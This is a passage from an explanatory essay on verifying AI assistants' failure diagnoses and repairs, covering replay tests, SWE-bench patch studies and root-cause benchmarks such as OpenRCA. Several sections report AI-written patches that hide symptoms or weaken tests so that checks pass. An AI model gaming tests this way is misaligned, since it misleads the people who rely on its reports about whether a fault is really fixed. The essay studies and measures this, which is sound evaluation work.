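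*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automates this kind of test. The program proposes a faulty step, edits the instruction or plan at that point, and replays the rest three times. A hypothesis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carried out the edit in at least two runs but succeeded in fewer than two and made little progress. Most other cases are inconclusive. On an easier set of tasks, the program validated 35% of its hypotheses, refuted 24% and left 29% inconclusive. On the hardest set, two-thirds were inconclusive.

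One refuted hypothesis was that a web-browsing agent had failed to find a data file. The program told the agent to open the file, which it had already opened. The agent complied and the task still failed, so finding the file wasn't the problem. Another replay was inconclusive because the intended change never took effect. The program told the agent to jump to the bottom of a web page, but the agent had no tool for doing so and scrolled down one screen instead. The researchers later added a tool for scrolling to the bottom and revised how the agent handled PDF files, after which the program could repair that case and two others.

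The validation rule doesn't compare edited runs with unedited ones. If unedited replays succeeded 30% of the time, at least two of three would succeed by luck in 22% of cases. Luck would matter much less on tasks as hard as those in Luan and colleagues' study, but a control would show how much it matters.

Ma and colleagues also found that several different edits could each repair the same failure. A successful edit therefore shows one way to avoid the failure, but the edited step needn't have been the original mistake. An edit that adds helpful information can fix a run that went wrong for other reasons. For example, Luan and colleagues repaired 20% of failures by intervening at a step that looked suspicious, compared with 4% at a random step and 1% at the last step. But only the interventions at suspicious steps included advice about the symptom, so the advice may explain some of the difference.

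#### Whether CUADebug tests its root causes

In *CUADebug*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate a computer through screenshots, mouse clicks and typing. Their collection contains 204 failed runs, each labelled with the step at which the failure began. Two annotators chose these labels by reading the records and tracing backwards from the failure to the earliest new mistake, without re-running anything. They chose the same step in 85.8% of cases before discussing their disagreements.

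That is good agreement, but the same records could have misled both annotators. In another labelled collection, Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 failures and judged the labels of 14 uncertain, mostly because the agents had attempted the task several times, making a different mistake each time.

Zhang and colleagues re-ran failures to test whether a diagnosis helps the agent do better. They restored 144 failed runs by Claude 4.5 Sonnet to the point one step before the labelled mistake and let the agent continue. It completed 13.89% of the tasks with only the history of its earlier run, 29.86% with their program's diagnosis and suggested correction, and 31.94% with the human annotators' version. The prompts differed in more than the diagnosis, so the researchers describe this as a comparison of whole packages.

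The improvement is good evidence that the guidance is useful. Testing the labels would require correcting only the labelled action, replaying the run many times, and comparing the results with unchanged replays and with corrections at other steps.

### Letting the reproducer grade the repair

A reproducer can also check whether an assistant has repaired a system, in place of a person or an LLM judge reading its report. In TraceRoot, a test from C and Yashwanth's *Executable Ground Truth*, an agent uses logs to investigate an incident in a system made of many small services, then edits the faulty source file. A reproducer runs the whole system to see whether the failure still happens. If it does, the agent gets no credit, however fluent its report.

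C and Yashwanth tested six models on five incidents. The three with reasoning switched on repaired all five, and the other three repaired one each. The weaker models failed mainly because they never finished, which someone grading only written diagnoses would have missed.

With only five incidents, the 95% interval for a model's true success rate is 57% to 100% if it scored five out of five, and 4% to 62% if it scored one out of five, so the ranges for any two models overlap. The three models in each group got the same score, which makes the gap between the groups more convincing, but all six faced the same five incidents. The scores also don't indicate whether a model that never finished had identified the cause.

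### How a fix can pass for the wrong reason

A clean replay after a repair shows only that the failure did not recur under the conditions of the replay. The repair may have left the cause in place.

Sometimes the change only hides the symptom. Restarting checkout during the backup would stop the timeouts for about a minute, long enough for a hurried engineer to think the problem was fixed. Retrying can hide a fault for much longer. If a request fails at random 20% of the time and the program retries it once, users see a failure only 4% of the time.

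A repair that changes several things at once is hard to interpret even if it works. Suppose the assistant's patch raises the pool to 50, adds a retry and extends the time limit from ten seconds to sixty, and a five-minute replay runs without failures. The longer limit alone would have produced the same result. During the backup, waiting times grow by about 0.2 seconds every second, so no request would time out until about six minutes in. The real overload lasted more than twenty minutes. The engineer needs to test the pool change without the other two.

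The copy may also differ from the real system. If it receives 120 requests a second instead of 200, checkout needs only about seven connections during the backup, and a pool of 10 looks fine. A small test database may fit entirely in memory, so a backup hardly slows it. The run with the original fault in place exposes both problems, because the failure won't recur if the copy's load is too light or its database is too small.

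#### Patches that satisfied weak tests

The best measurements of this problem come from AI-written patches. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined patches from three AI tools that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real programming problems. That benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed each problem. When the researchers also ran the developers' other tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed.

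They then had a language model write new tests to expose differences between each patch and the developers' own fix, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 4 were clearly right and 51 remained uncertain. Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all the passing patches were wrong, which is probably low because it relies on the clear cases.

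In one example, a mathematics library failed to create an ordinary point and gave an error saying that imaginary coordinates were not permitted. This happened only when the user had switched off automatic evaluation. The AI's patch skipped the check whenever evaluation was off. The error disappeared and the tests passed, but the library would now accept points with imaginary coordinates. The actual fault was in how the check identified imaginary numbers.

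*Dynamic analysis enhances issue resolution* (2026) describes a similar case from the same library. One agent patched the file where the program crashed, so that it converted the bad values it received. Another agent traced the execution back to a different file and corrected the code that produced those values. Raising checkout's time limit would be the first kind of repair.

*SWE-ABS* (2026) classified 100 patches that passed the original tests but failed stronger ones. In 47% the logic was wrong, and in 35% the repair covered the main case but missed others. *Beyond Fail-to-Pass* (2026) lists symptom suppression and incomplete repair among the ways an incorrect fix can pass a test that reproduces a bug.

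Security repairs appear to be worse. *SoK* (2026), a review of a competition in which AI systems found and repaired vulnerabilities, reports that 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from another passed every automatic check but failed manual review. Some stopped the crash without repairing the defect that caused it.

Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) explain in *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* that replaying a crash can't expose a patch that repairs only the symptom. The program may reach the same defect by other routes, but a patch that blocks the recorded route still passes. Experts reviewed 305 patches that had passed the replay checks and judged that 57 repaired only the symptom. The checks also couldn't distinguish the researchers' own system from OpenAI's Codex, even with new computer-generated crashing inputs. In a blind comparison on 144 vulnerabilities,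 experts preferred the researchers' patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, and saw no difference in 37.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI patches that passed the benchmark's tests, after adjusting for how often they rejected human patches. But maintainers also reject patches for poor style, so this is not an estimate of how many were wrong. They also rejected about a third of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted at the time.

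#### Making the test harder to satisfy

An assistant that can edit the test can make it pass without fixing the failure. *ORCA* (2026), a paper on repairing systems made of many small services, lists patches that pass only because they weaken the test, and others that change code unrelated to the failing request. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on the programming language PHP in which the patched program helped determine whether its own tests passed. The engineer should keep the reproducer where the assistant can't change it.

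Wu and colleagues also distinguish tests that the assistant can run while it works from tests that somebody holds back until it has finished. If the assistant has run the reproducer twenty times and revised its patch after each failure, the patch may work only on the reproducer. For the checkout failure, the engineer could hold back traffic recorded on another day, or a replay in which the backup starts before the release.

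Stricter tests can also reject good repairs. In 53 cases, the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* required details of the developers' own patch, and the researchers had to correct them. So when a repair fails a test, someone also needs to check whether the test's requirements were right.

*SoK* (Khurana and Jain, 2025), a separate review of security agents, grades checks of a fix on five levels. The last column applies these levels to checkout.

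| Level | Check on a security fix | Equivalent for checkout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program still runs | Checkout starts and accepts an order |
| 2 | The original attack no longer works | The replay with the backup on is clean |
| 3 | The program's other functions still work | The shop's other tests pass |
| 4 | Scans and random inputs reveal no vulnerabilities | Fifty connections don't crowd out the database's other users |
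| 5 | The root cause and its variants are gone | Other slow jobs and heavier traffic don't bring the timeouts back |

A repair that only hides the symptom can pass the first three levels. The fifth level is more likely to expose it, because the engineer varies how the cause could produce symptoms.

A rerun can also produce an accepted answer when nothing has been repaired. Luan and colleagues describe an agent that had to work out how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The web pages it retrieved didn't contain the data, and the original run failed. In a plain rerun, the agent still lacked the data but answered 30%, acknowledging that the figure came from general historical patterns. The benchmark accepted this answer.

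### When a replay is impossible or unsafe

Some failures are too harmful to recreate on a live system, such as deleting customers' data or charging them twice. A realistic copy of the system may cost too much, and an outside service involved in the failure may no longer behave as it did.

Removing a suspected cause from a live system is usually safer than putting it back. If a service runs on many servers, a company can apply the fix to a few, chosen at random, and compare their failure rate with that of the rest. The untouched servers act as the control, so a failure that ends by itself should end in both groups. The company then extends the fix in stages and stops if errors rise. The comparison is less reliable if the servers share an overloaded component, because fixing a few may help or harm the others.

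In a natural comparison, conditions varied without anyone planning it. If the same backup ran during busy hours last week, when the pool was still 50, and checkout had no trouble, that resembles the third replay. The period from 14:00 to 14:02, with the new release and no backup, resembles the second replay, but it is too short to prove much, and the release may not have reached every machine. Traffic could also have been lighter last week, so the engineer should compare several occasions and check the request rate on each.

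A partial replay tests one step in the propagation path. The engineer could run the backup on a copy of the database, without rebuilding the rest of the shop, and measure how long a typical checkout query takes. If the time doesn't change, and the copy is about as large and busy as the real database, the backup probably didn't slow the real one. If the time rises from 40 milliseconds to 60, the result supports the most doubtful step, and she can then calculate whether queries that slow would fill the pool.

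If none of these is possible, she should record a provisional conclusion, the reasons for it, and the observations that would overturn it. For checkout, she might write, "The smaller pool and the backup together probably caused the timeouts. I have not replayed the failure. Timeouts with the pool at 50, or a busy-hour backup without timeouts while the pool was 10, would count against this explanation. I will review it after the next three backups."

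## How assistants do on faults whose cause is known

Engineers often have to act before anyone can replay a failure. In the meantime, they can check how often the assistant was right about other failures whose causes people established without relying on it. A log of confirmed diagnoses from their own company would be the best guide, but a company that has just bought an assistant won't have one. The usual substitute is a benchmark, which is a collection of failures with known causes and a rule for scoring the answers.

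### Where the known causes come from

Most benchmarks use fault injection, or breaking a system on purpose. *TORAI* (2026), which introduces a diagnostic method, is a typical example. It used three demonstration systems and six kinds of fault, such as a memory leak, a network delay and a program that hogs the processor. It injected each fault into several services and repeated each combination three times, which gave 90 failures per system.

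Researchers who inject a fault into a system know what they changed, but not whether it caused the problems that followed. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) injected faults into Train-Ticket, a demonstration ticket-booking system with 50 services. They found its default memory settings made some services slow down unpredictably under heavier traffic. If they hadn't corrected the settings before injecting faults, they might have blamed a fault for a slowdown that would have happened anyway.

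Many injected faults also have no visible effect. Fang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults and kept only those that users would have noticed because significantly more requests failed or responses became much slower. Only 1,430 (16%) passed. A benchmark that skips this check may include cases where there was no failure to explain.

The other source of known causes is engineers' reports on real incidents. These incidents are more varied than injected faults, but the recorded cause can be wrong. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes an outage at a large cloud company. An engineer saw the number of active database sessions fall from 391 to 52 while the database rejected connections, and diagnosed a database fault. Half an hour later, a colleague reported that fixing the database hadn't helped. Processor use in another part of the system had jumped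 from 1.6% to 98%, and restarting that part ended the outage. If the outage had ended on its own during that half hour, the first diagnosis would probably have stayed in the report, and a benchmark built from it would have rejected the correct diagnosis.

### What each scoring rule accepts

If a benchmark included the checkout incident with the reference answer "The release cut the pool to 10 and the backup slowed the database," a poor answer could pass under any of the common scoring rules.

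| Scoring rule | What counts as right | A poor answer that could pass |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | Wording close to the reference | "The release cut the pool to 10 and the backup never slowed the database" |
| Component | The right part of the system | "Checkout", chosen because the errors appeared there |
| Component, time and reason | A match on all three | "Checkout, 14:00, pool too small", guessed from a list of options |
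| Verified path | A right cause and the chain of effects leading to the symptom | The chain from the smaller pool to the timeouts, without the backup |

The wrong sentence in the first row shares 13 of its 14 words with the reference, while a correct answer such as "too few connections once a nightly dump made queries slow" shares none. Riddell and colleagues warn that similarity scores can hide partly wrong diagnoses.

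*A Multi-Dataset Benchmark for Evaluating LLM Agents in Microservice Failure Diagnosis* (2026) argues against scoring only the component an assistant names, because that score can't distinguish evidence-based reasoning from "keyword luck". It includes 400 cases from a 2025 competition that also gave assistants credit for the key evidence their reasoning covered. Other benchmarks rely less on what the assistant writes. In Cloud-OpsBench, Wang and colleagues check which records the assistant retrieved, and TraceRoot runs the repaired system to see whether it still fails.

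### OpenRCA

*OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known benchmark for language models. The benchmark has 335 failures: 51 from a telecom database system, 136 from a bank and 148 from an online market. The logs, metrics and request traces come to 68.5 gigabytes, or about 523 million lines. Each question gives a 30-minute period and asks for one or more of three things: the component at fault, the time the failure started and the reason for it. An answer earns one point if everything the question asked for is right, and zero otherwise. Times must be correct to within a minute.

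An assistant that finds the right component and time but the wrong reason therefore scores zero. But some questions ask for only one of the three, and the assistant is given lists of the possible components and reasons. If the bank's lists contained only the 14 components and 8 reasons that occur in its answers, a random guess would be right about the component one time in 14, and about both the component and the reason one time in 112.

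In January 2025, the best score came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which got everything right in 11.34% of cases. It ran in RCA-Agent, a program that Xu and colleagues wrote to search the records with code. Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025) leaderboard also lists scores with partial credit. By that measure, Gemini 1.5 Pro came first with 24.18%, compared with Claude's 17.31%, although Gemini got everything right in only 6.27% of cases.

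Newer models do much better:

| Assistant | OpenRCA score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet in RCA-Agent | 11.3% |
| GPT-5.5 in RCA-Agent | 31.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.9% |
| GLM-5.2 in RCA-Agent | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 44.9% |
| GLM-5.2 in Codex | 46.1% |

LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* (2026) page lists the Claude Opus 4.6 result as self-reported. The GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 results come from Huang and colleagues. The 46.1% score appears to be the highest published for the whole benchmark, though it may not be strictly comparable with the 2025 figures. Neither 44.9% nor 46.1% corresponds to a whole number of cases out of 335, so Huang and colleagues probably averaged the three systems' scores or used only some of the cases. Even with all 335 cases, the margin of error would be about five points, too wide to show which of the top two did better. Huang and colleagues' own system, OpsHarness, which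 extracts lessons from past diagnoses, reached 59.0%, but that is an average across four models and more than one benchmark.

Much of the remaining difficulty seems to come from not knowing enough about the particular system. In one telecom case, the assistant blamed the largest jump it could find, which was in a count of network errors that was always noisy under load. The real cause was a processor overload that looked small in absolute terms but was far above that component's usual level of nearly zero. Gopal and Krishnan give the published scores of another system, RCAFlow, with and without its collection of rules about faults. Its combined score across all 335 cases was 39% with the rules and 12% without.

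Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) ran five models on the whole benchmark and sorted the models' failures into 12 types. According to Gopal and Krishnan's summary, the most common types affected both stronger and weaker models, and rewording the instructions didn't eliminate them.

### Whether the records contain the answer

An assistant can also score zero because nobody could have worked out the answer from the data. Traversal's *OpenRCA Isn’t Root Cause Analysis* makes this criticism of three of the bank cases:

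- In case 0, the answer is high memory use on a database server. Memory use was about 98% before, during and after the fault, so nothing in the data marks when it began.
- In case 60, the answer is a full disk on one web server. Thirteen components behaved abnormally, many of them more so than that server.
- In case 47, the answer is a processor overload on one of two servers whose records look nearly identical.

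Traversal sells an AI system for investigating incidents, and its article presents that system as the better approach. The company also publishes a competing benchmark of 1,079 tasks, *ORCA-Bench*, and reports that leading models have low accuracy on it. Despite this commercial interest, anyone can check the article's three examples by downloading the data and plotting the memory use. But Traversal chose the examples, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

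Xu and colleagues had three engineers check 412 failures against the records and remove those with missing data, no identifiable cause, or evidence that pointed to a different cause. The three disputed cases were still among the 335 that remained.

In a July 2026 paper, Gopal and Krishnan looked for evidence of the labelled causes in 70 cases from one of the two market installations. The labelled component had abnormal metrics in 69 of them, and in 65 there were abnormal readings close enough to the labelled start time to count as correct. This reduces the concern about missing data, but it doesn't answer Traversal's criticism. Gopal and Krishnan didn't audit the bank cases, and they already knew the labelled causes when they searched. Case 60 could pass the same audit because the labelled server did behave abnormally, even though a dozen other servers did too.

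I think Traversal is probably right that some cases are impossible to solve because data is missing, but those cases are unlikely to explain most of the wrong answers. If 10% of the cases were impossible, a perfect investigator could still score about 90%, twice the current best. When Gopal and Krishnan used their extracted rules and dropped the fixed procedure, their system's score on one market installation rose from 14% to 42%. These changes couldn't have helped so much if missing data had been the main obstacle.

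OpenRCA also gives no credit for "undecided", which might be the best answer to case 0, so it rewards guessing.

### Right answers without a verified path

The original OpenRCA benchmark also doesn't record how each cause led to the symptom. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new benchmark of 500 failures, each with a propagation path from cause to symptom. Its method, PAVE, reconstructs the path by starting from the injected fault and working forward through its effects. Working backwards from the symptom is harder because many causes can produce the same symptom.

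*OpenRCA2 v1* (2026) describes a 500-case version of the data. Each case includes a record of the injected fault, the logs, metrics and request traces from before and during it, and a graph of the affected services, all of which a forward check can use. For checkout, the check would start with the cut from 50 connections to 10. It would then look for requests that had to wait for a connection, which no request did before the cut, and finally for timeouts among those requests. If the records showed no waiting, the path from the cut to the timeouts would be missing a step.

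Injecting the fault establishes only where the path begins. The later links still depend on comparing records, so two services that slowed down for separate reasons could be linked by mistake. The curators also dropped cases whose graph contained a loop, which keeps the paths clear but excludes failures that make themselves worse, such as an overload that makes users retry, which adds load.

Fang and colleagues tested 11 models, with these average results:

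| What the answer had to contain | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Exactly the right set of causes | 20.7% |
| At least one right service | 76.0% |
| At least one right service, with a verified path to the symptom | 61.5% |

When the models named a correct service, they failed to connect it to the symptom by a verified path about 19% of the time (14.5 out of 76.0). An engineer who saw only the name could not spot these cases.

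The drop from 76.0% to 20.7% is much larger. Some of the failures have more than one injected fault. One hotel-booking case had faults in two services, so a model that named only one would pass the lenient test and fail the strict one. A model that listed several possible causes and happened to include the right one would get the same result. For the checkout failure, the answer "The release caused it" would also pass only the lenient test, because it omits the backup.

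A related collection, *OpenRCA-2.0-Lite v1*, also scores how closely the assistant's graph of effects matches the verified one. It uses F1, which combines the share of the assistant's links that are right (precision) with the share of the true links that it found (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the true graph has three links and the assistant draws four, two of which are correct. Precision is then 1/2, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. Listing every possible link would raise recall but lower precision.

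Coding agents also sometimes reach the right patch by luck. *DataTrace* (2026) cites a study, AgentLens, in which 0.5% to 23.2% of the runs that passed the tests, depending on the model, got there through chaotic or unverified steps.

### Whether the tests are too easy

In their 2025 paper, Fang, Zhang and colleagues tested how much skill the older benchmarks require. They wrote a crude program, SimpleRCA, that raises an alert when a metric is unusually high, when a service's slowest requests take several times longer than normal, or when words such as "ERROR" appear many times in its log. The program then picks the service with the most alerts as the cause.

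On six datasets from a collection called RCAEval, SimpleRCA ranked the right service first in 58% of cases on average, compared with 24% for BARO, a published statistical method. That figure somewhat understates BARO's performance, because it often ranked the right service second or third. Both methods usually placed the right service in the top three, with averages of 91% for SimpleRCA and 88% for BARO. SimpleRCA lost by a wide margin only on the two datasets from a method called Eadro, scoring 81% on one of them to Eadro's 99%. Fang and colleagues attribute Eadro's high scores largely to test cases that resembled its training cases.

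SimpleRCA did well because in 68% of the 737 cases, only the service with the injected fault had strong symptoms, so the service with the strongest symptoms was the right answer. Another 18% had no strong symptoms in any service, and only 14% had stronger symptoms in a different service.

The 1,430 validated failures were harder. Eleven published methods ranked the right service first in 21% of cases on average, and the best did so in 37%. None of the eleven is a language model, so these figures don't predict how an AI assistant would do. Researchers still test assistants on the older datasets. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.5 in Codex scored 57.4% on RCAEval, about the same as SimpleRCA, although the two tests may have used different cases or scoring.

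### Planted faults and real incidents

Xu and colleagues describe OpenRCA's failures as real-world cases, but Traversal, like Gopal and Krishnan, calls them injected faults. An injected fault usually has one cause, a clear start and a known location. The checkout failure had two causes, each harmless alone. If researchers had set up the small pool as the fault without noticing the backup, their reference answer would name only the pool. An assistant that correctly named both could then lose the point because the backup would be marked as a wrong cause.

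Real investigations also use information that benchmarks leave out. Traversal points out that OpenRCA has no record of software releases or changes to settings, which often reveal the cause of a real failure. An assistant with only the kinds of data in OpenRCA could have noticed that checkout was short of connections, but it couldn't have found the change that shrank the connection pool.

Edge Delta's *Can AI find the commit that broke prod?* (2026) gives the assistant a list of recent code changes and tests whether it can find the one that caused the failure. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon both scored 100% on its 36 scenarios, and GLM-5.2 scored 98.1%, more than twice its best OpenRCA score. Edge Delta sells monitoring software, so it also has a commercial interest in the subject, but the gap is plausible because choosing from a list of changes is a much narrower task than OpenRCA's.

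*ITBench-AA* (2026), which Artificial Analysis developed with IBM, tests how well models diagnose failures in Kubernetes systems by reading logs and following dependencies. When the benchmark launched in May 2026, Artificial Analysis reported scores of 47% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% for GPT-5.5. Longer investigations didn't lead to higher accuracy.

### LLM judges as graders

A simple program can compare a component's name with the reference, but somebody has to read a diagnosis in free text, and with hundreds of cases that is usually an LLM judge. A judge with the reference answer has an easier task than a reviewer without one, but its mistakes still change the score. Suppose an assistant is right 45% of the time, and the judge accepts 95% of right diagnoses and 15% of wrong ones. The assistant's score will be

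0.45 × 0.95 + 0.55 × 0.15 = 0.51

If people grade a sample of the same answers, researchers can estimate the judge's two acceptance rates and correct the score:

share right = (score − rate for wrong answers) / (rate for right answers − rate for wrong answers)

Here that gives (0.51 − 0.15)/(0.95 − 0.15), or 45%. Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models similar to themselves, so the judge is probably more lenient with some assistants than with others. If it is, the correction has to use separate rates for each assistant.

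Benchmarks more often report one overall figure for agreement between the judge and people. Traversal, for example, says agreement on ORCA-Bench is nearly perfect. That is good evidence that the judge is reliable, but a judge can agree with people on most answers and still accept many plausible wrong ones, which are the most likely to mislead an engineer.

People don't always agree about causes either. Gopal and Krishnan used GPT-5.2 to classify its own mistakes, then had two engineers check a sample. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.70 between the model and one engineer, 0.92 between the model and the other, and only 0.63 between the two engineers. Both engineers had seen the right answers, so this doesn't show that any of them could have found the causes unaided.

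### Answers the model may have seen before

Microsoft released the OpenRCA failures in January 2025, using data from a series of public competitions that began in 2018. The training data of models built after the release may include the questions and answers. Each question gives the date and time of the failure, which would make a memorised answer easier to recall. Scores below 50% suggest that no model has memorised most of the benchmark, but a model would gain ten points by memorising 34 answers it would otherwise have got wrong.

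Researchers can also accidentally build answers into an assistant. Gopal and Krishnan wrote some of their rules by studying failures from the same datasets they used for testing. With those rules, the score rose from 35% to 57% on the telecom cases and from 28% to 37% on the bank cases. When they excluded the failures they had studied, only the telecom gain was still statistically significant.

A company can avoid both problems by injecting faults into a copy of its own system and keeping the answers private. Twenty such cases would give only a rough score, but it would show how well the assistant does on the company's own system.

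### What a score is worth at checkout

A benchmark score can serve as the starting probability for a new diagnosis if the new failure resembles the test cases and the diagnosis makes the same kind of claim the benchmark scored. If the checkout failure resembled those in OpenRCA 2.0, the engineer might start at 76% for the claim that the release was one of the causes and 21% for the claim that it was the only one. The 76% is well above the 10% she needs to roll back the release, but the 21% is far below the 90% she needs to close the case.

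An assistant will probably score differently on a reader's own system than on a benchmark. With GPT-5.5, RCA-Agent scored 31.8% on OpenRCA, for which Xu and colleagues designed it, and 1.9% on RCAEval. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu (2026) tested choosing a diagnostic method by its results on other systems. The chosen method was the lower-scoring one on up to 5 of 11 new systems, and in the worst case its accuracy was 24.8 points below that of the better method.

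As the shop confirms more diagnoses, its own record should therefore replace the benchmark score. A simple way to combine them is to treat the benchmark as a small number of past cases:

estimate = (*w* × *s* + *k*) / (*w* + *n*)

Here *s* is the benchmark score, *w* is how many of the shop's own cases the engineer thinks that score is worth, and *k* is how many of the shop's *n* confirmed cases the assistant got right. If the score is 45% and is worth ten cases, and the assistant got 16 of 20 confirmed cases right, the estimate is (4.5 + 16)/30, or 68%. The less the benchmark resembles the shop's system, the smaller *w* should be.

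A direct test can outweigh even an excellent record. Suppose the assistant had been right in 95% of similar cases, so the engineer started with odds of 19 to 1 in favor of its diagnosis, "release alone". The replay with a pool of 10 and no backup ran without failures, which is 49 times as likely if that diagnosis is wrong as if it is right. That result would lower the probability of the diagnosis from 95% to 28%.
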